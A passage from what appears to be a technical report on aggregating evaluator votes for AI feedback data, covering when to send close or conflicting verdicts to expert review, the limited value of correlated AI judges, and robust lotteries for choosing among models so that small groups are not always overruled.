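The workload therefore depends mostly on how contested the responses are. If four reviewers each spend ten minutes on a case, 905 cases would take about 600 hours and 3,538 would take about 2,400. The extra votes would be a small fraction of the original 250,000, but each expert vote may cost much more.

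The two triggers serve different purposes. If panels are random and evaluators are equally accurate, a conflict between the verdicts adds no information about the right answer beyond the pooled margin, because chance alone assigned evaluators to panels. A developer who only wants to correct factual errors could then review the 769 one-vote leads in the first column and skip the other 136 cases. If panels represent real groups, a conflict may mean that most groups oppose the overall majority, which is worth investigating even when the lead is large.

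Extra review of a close vote may be worthwhile for a dangerous output, but it is hard to justify for a choice between two writing styles, because each additional correct verdict takes many votes. Suppose 25 evaluators split 13–12 on a factual question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then also right 60% of the time. If four equally accurate reviewers add their votes to the original 25, accuracy rises to 68%, a net gain of one correct verdict for every 12 cases reviewed, or 48 extra votes.

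The objection is stronger if reviewers share the evaluators' errors. If reviewers repeated the majority's answer in half the cases, the gain would halve and each additional correct verdict would take 96 votes. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones, so adding judges of the same kind may achieve very little. Reviewers should have evidence that the first panel lacked, such as the result of running the code or a source that confirms the claim.

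Review can also miss shared errors, because a panel that is wrong by a wide margin triggers neither rule. In Shu's test on code, most of the panel's errors did not come from close votes. The developer should also review a random sample of uncontested cases. If 9% of them were wrong, as in Kohli's unanimous votes on MNLI, a sample of 100 would contain about nine errors on average.

### Use a robust lottery for several options

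When a developer chooses among several models or responses, a maximal lottery selects the option that beats every rival by pooled majority, if one exists. It can still serve a small group badly. Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which protects against changes in how much each group counts.

The method starts with a table of margins M for each group. For every pair of options, it records the share of the group that prefers the first minus the share that prefers the second. The developer then chooses a number ρ between 0 and 1, the largest share of the total weight that may shift from some groups to others. The robust lottery is the set of probabilities p that maximises

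min over w and q of pᵀM(w)q,

where w is any allowed weighting of the groups, M(w) is the weighted average of their tables, and q is any rival lottery. In other words, it does as well as possible against the strongest rival under the least favourable weighting. With ρ = 0 it is the ordinary maximal lottery, and with ρ = 1 it considers only the worst-served group.

Suppose 60% of a group of 90 people prefer X to Y, but only 10% of a group of ten do. X has 55% support overall, so the ordinary lottery always picks it, and therefore wins only 10% of comparisons with Y in the small group. With ρ = 1, the robust lottery picks X 20% of the time and Y 80%, so in each group it wins 42% of comparisons with that group's favourite.

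The robust lottery therefore usually picks the option that 55 of the 100 people reject. It is a way to overrule the majority on purpose, so a developer who wants to avoid reversals should keep ρ small. If ρ is below 0.1 in this example, X beats Y under every allowed weighting and the lottery always picks X.

Khalaf and colleagues prove a guarantee for developers who know each group's preferences but must estimate the groups' sizes from a sample. For their LMArena votes, the formula sets ρ at about 0.024. With 95% confidence, the robust lottery then wins at least 45% of comparisons with any rival in the true population. This guarantee is a weak reason to prefer the robust lottery, because a lemma in the same proof implies at least 47.6% for the ordinary lottery. The stronger reason is that the robust lottery is designed to protect the worst-served group.

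The experiments support that argument. Khalaf and colleagues fitted the lotteries to 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. As ρ increased, the win rate in the worst-served group improved, while the best-served groups lost a little. The paper shows the size of the gain in charts but does not give a single figure. The results also became more stable. On LMArena, the ordinary lottery's win rate was about six percentage points higher on the votes used to fit it than on new ones, and this gap fell to about two points with ρ = 1.

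The ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices over several models. Under the robust lottery, users would get different models on different occasions, which makes the system harder to test. If the developer can tell which group a user belongs to, for example from the language of the prompt, a simpler solution is to give X to the group of 90 and Y to the group of ten, so that neither group's majority overrules the other's.
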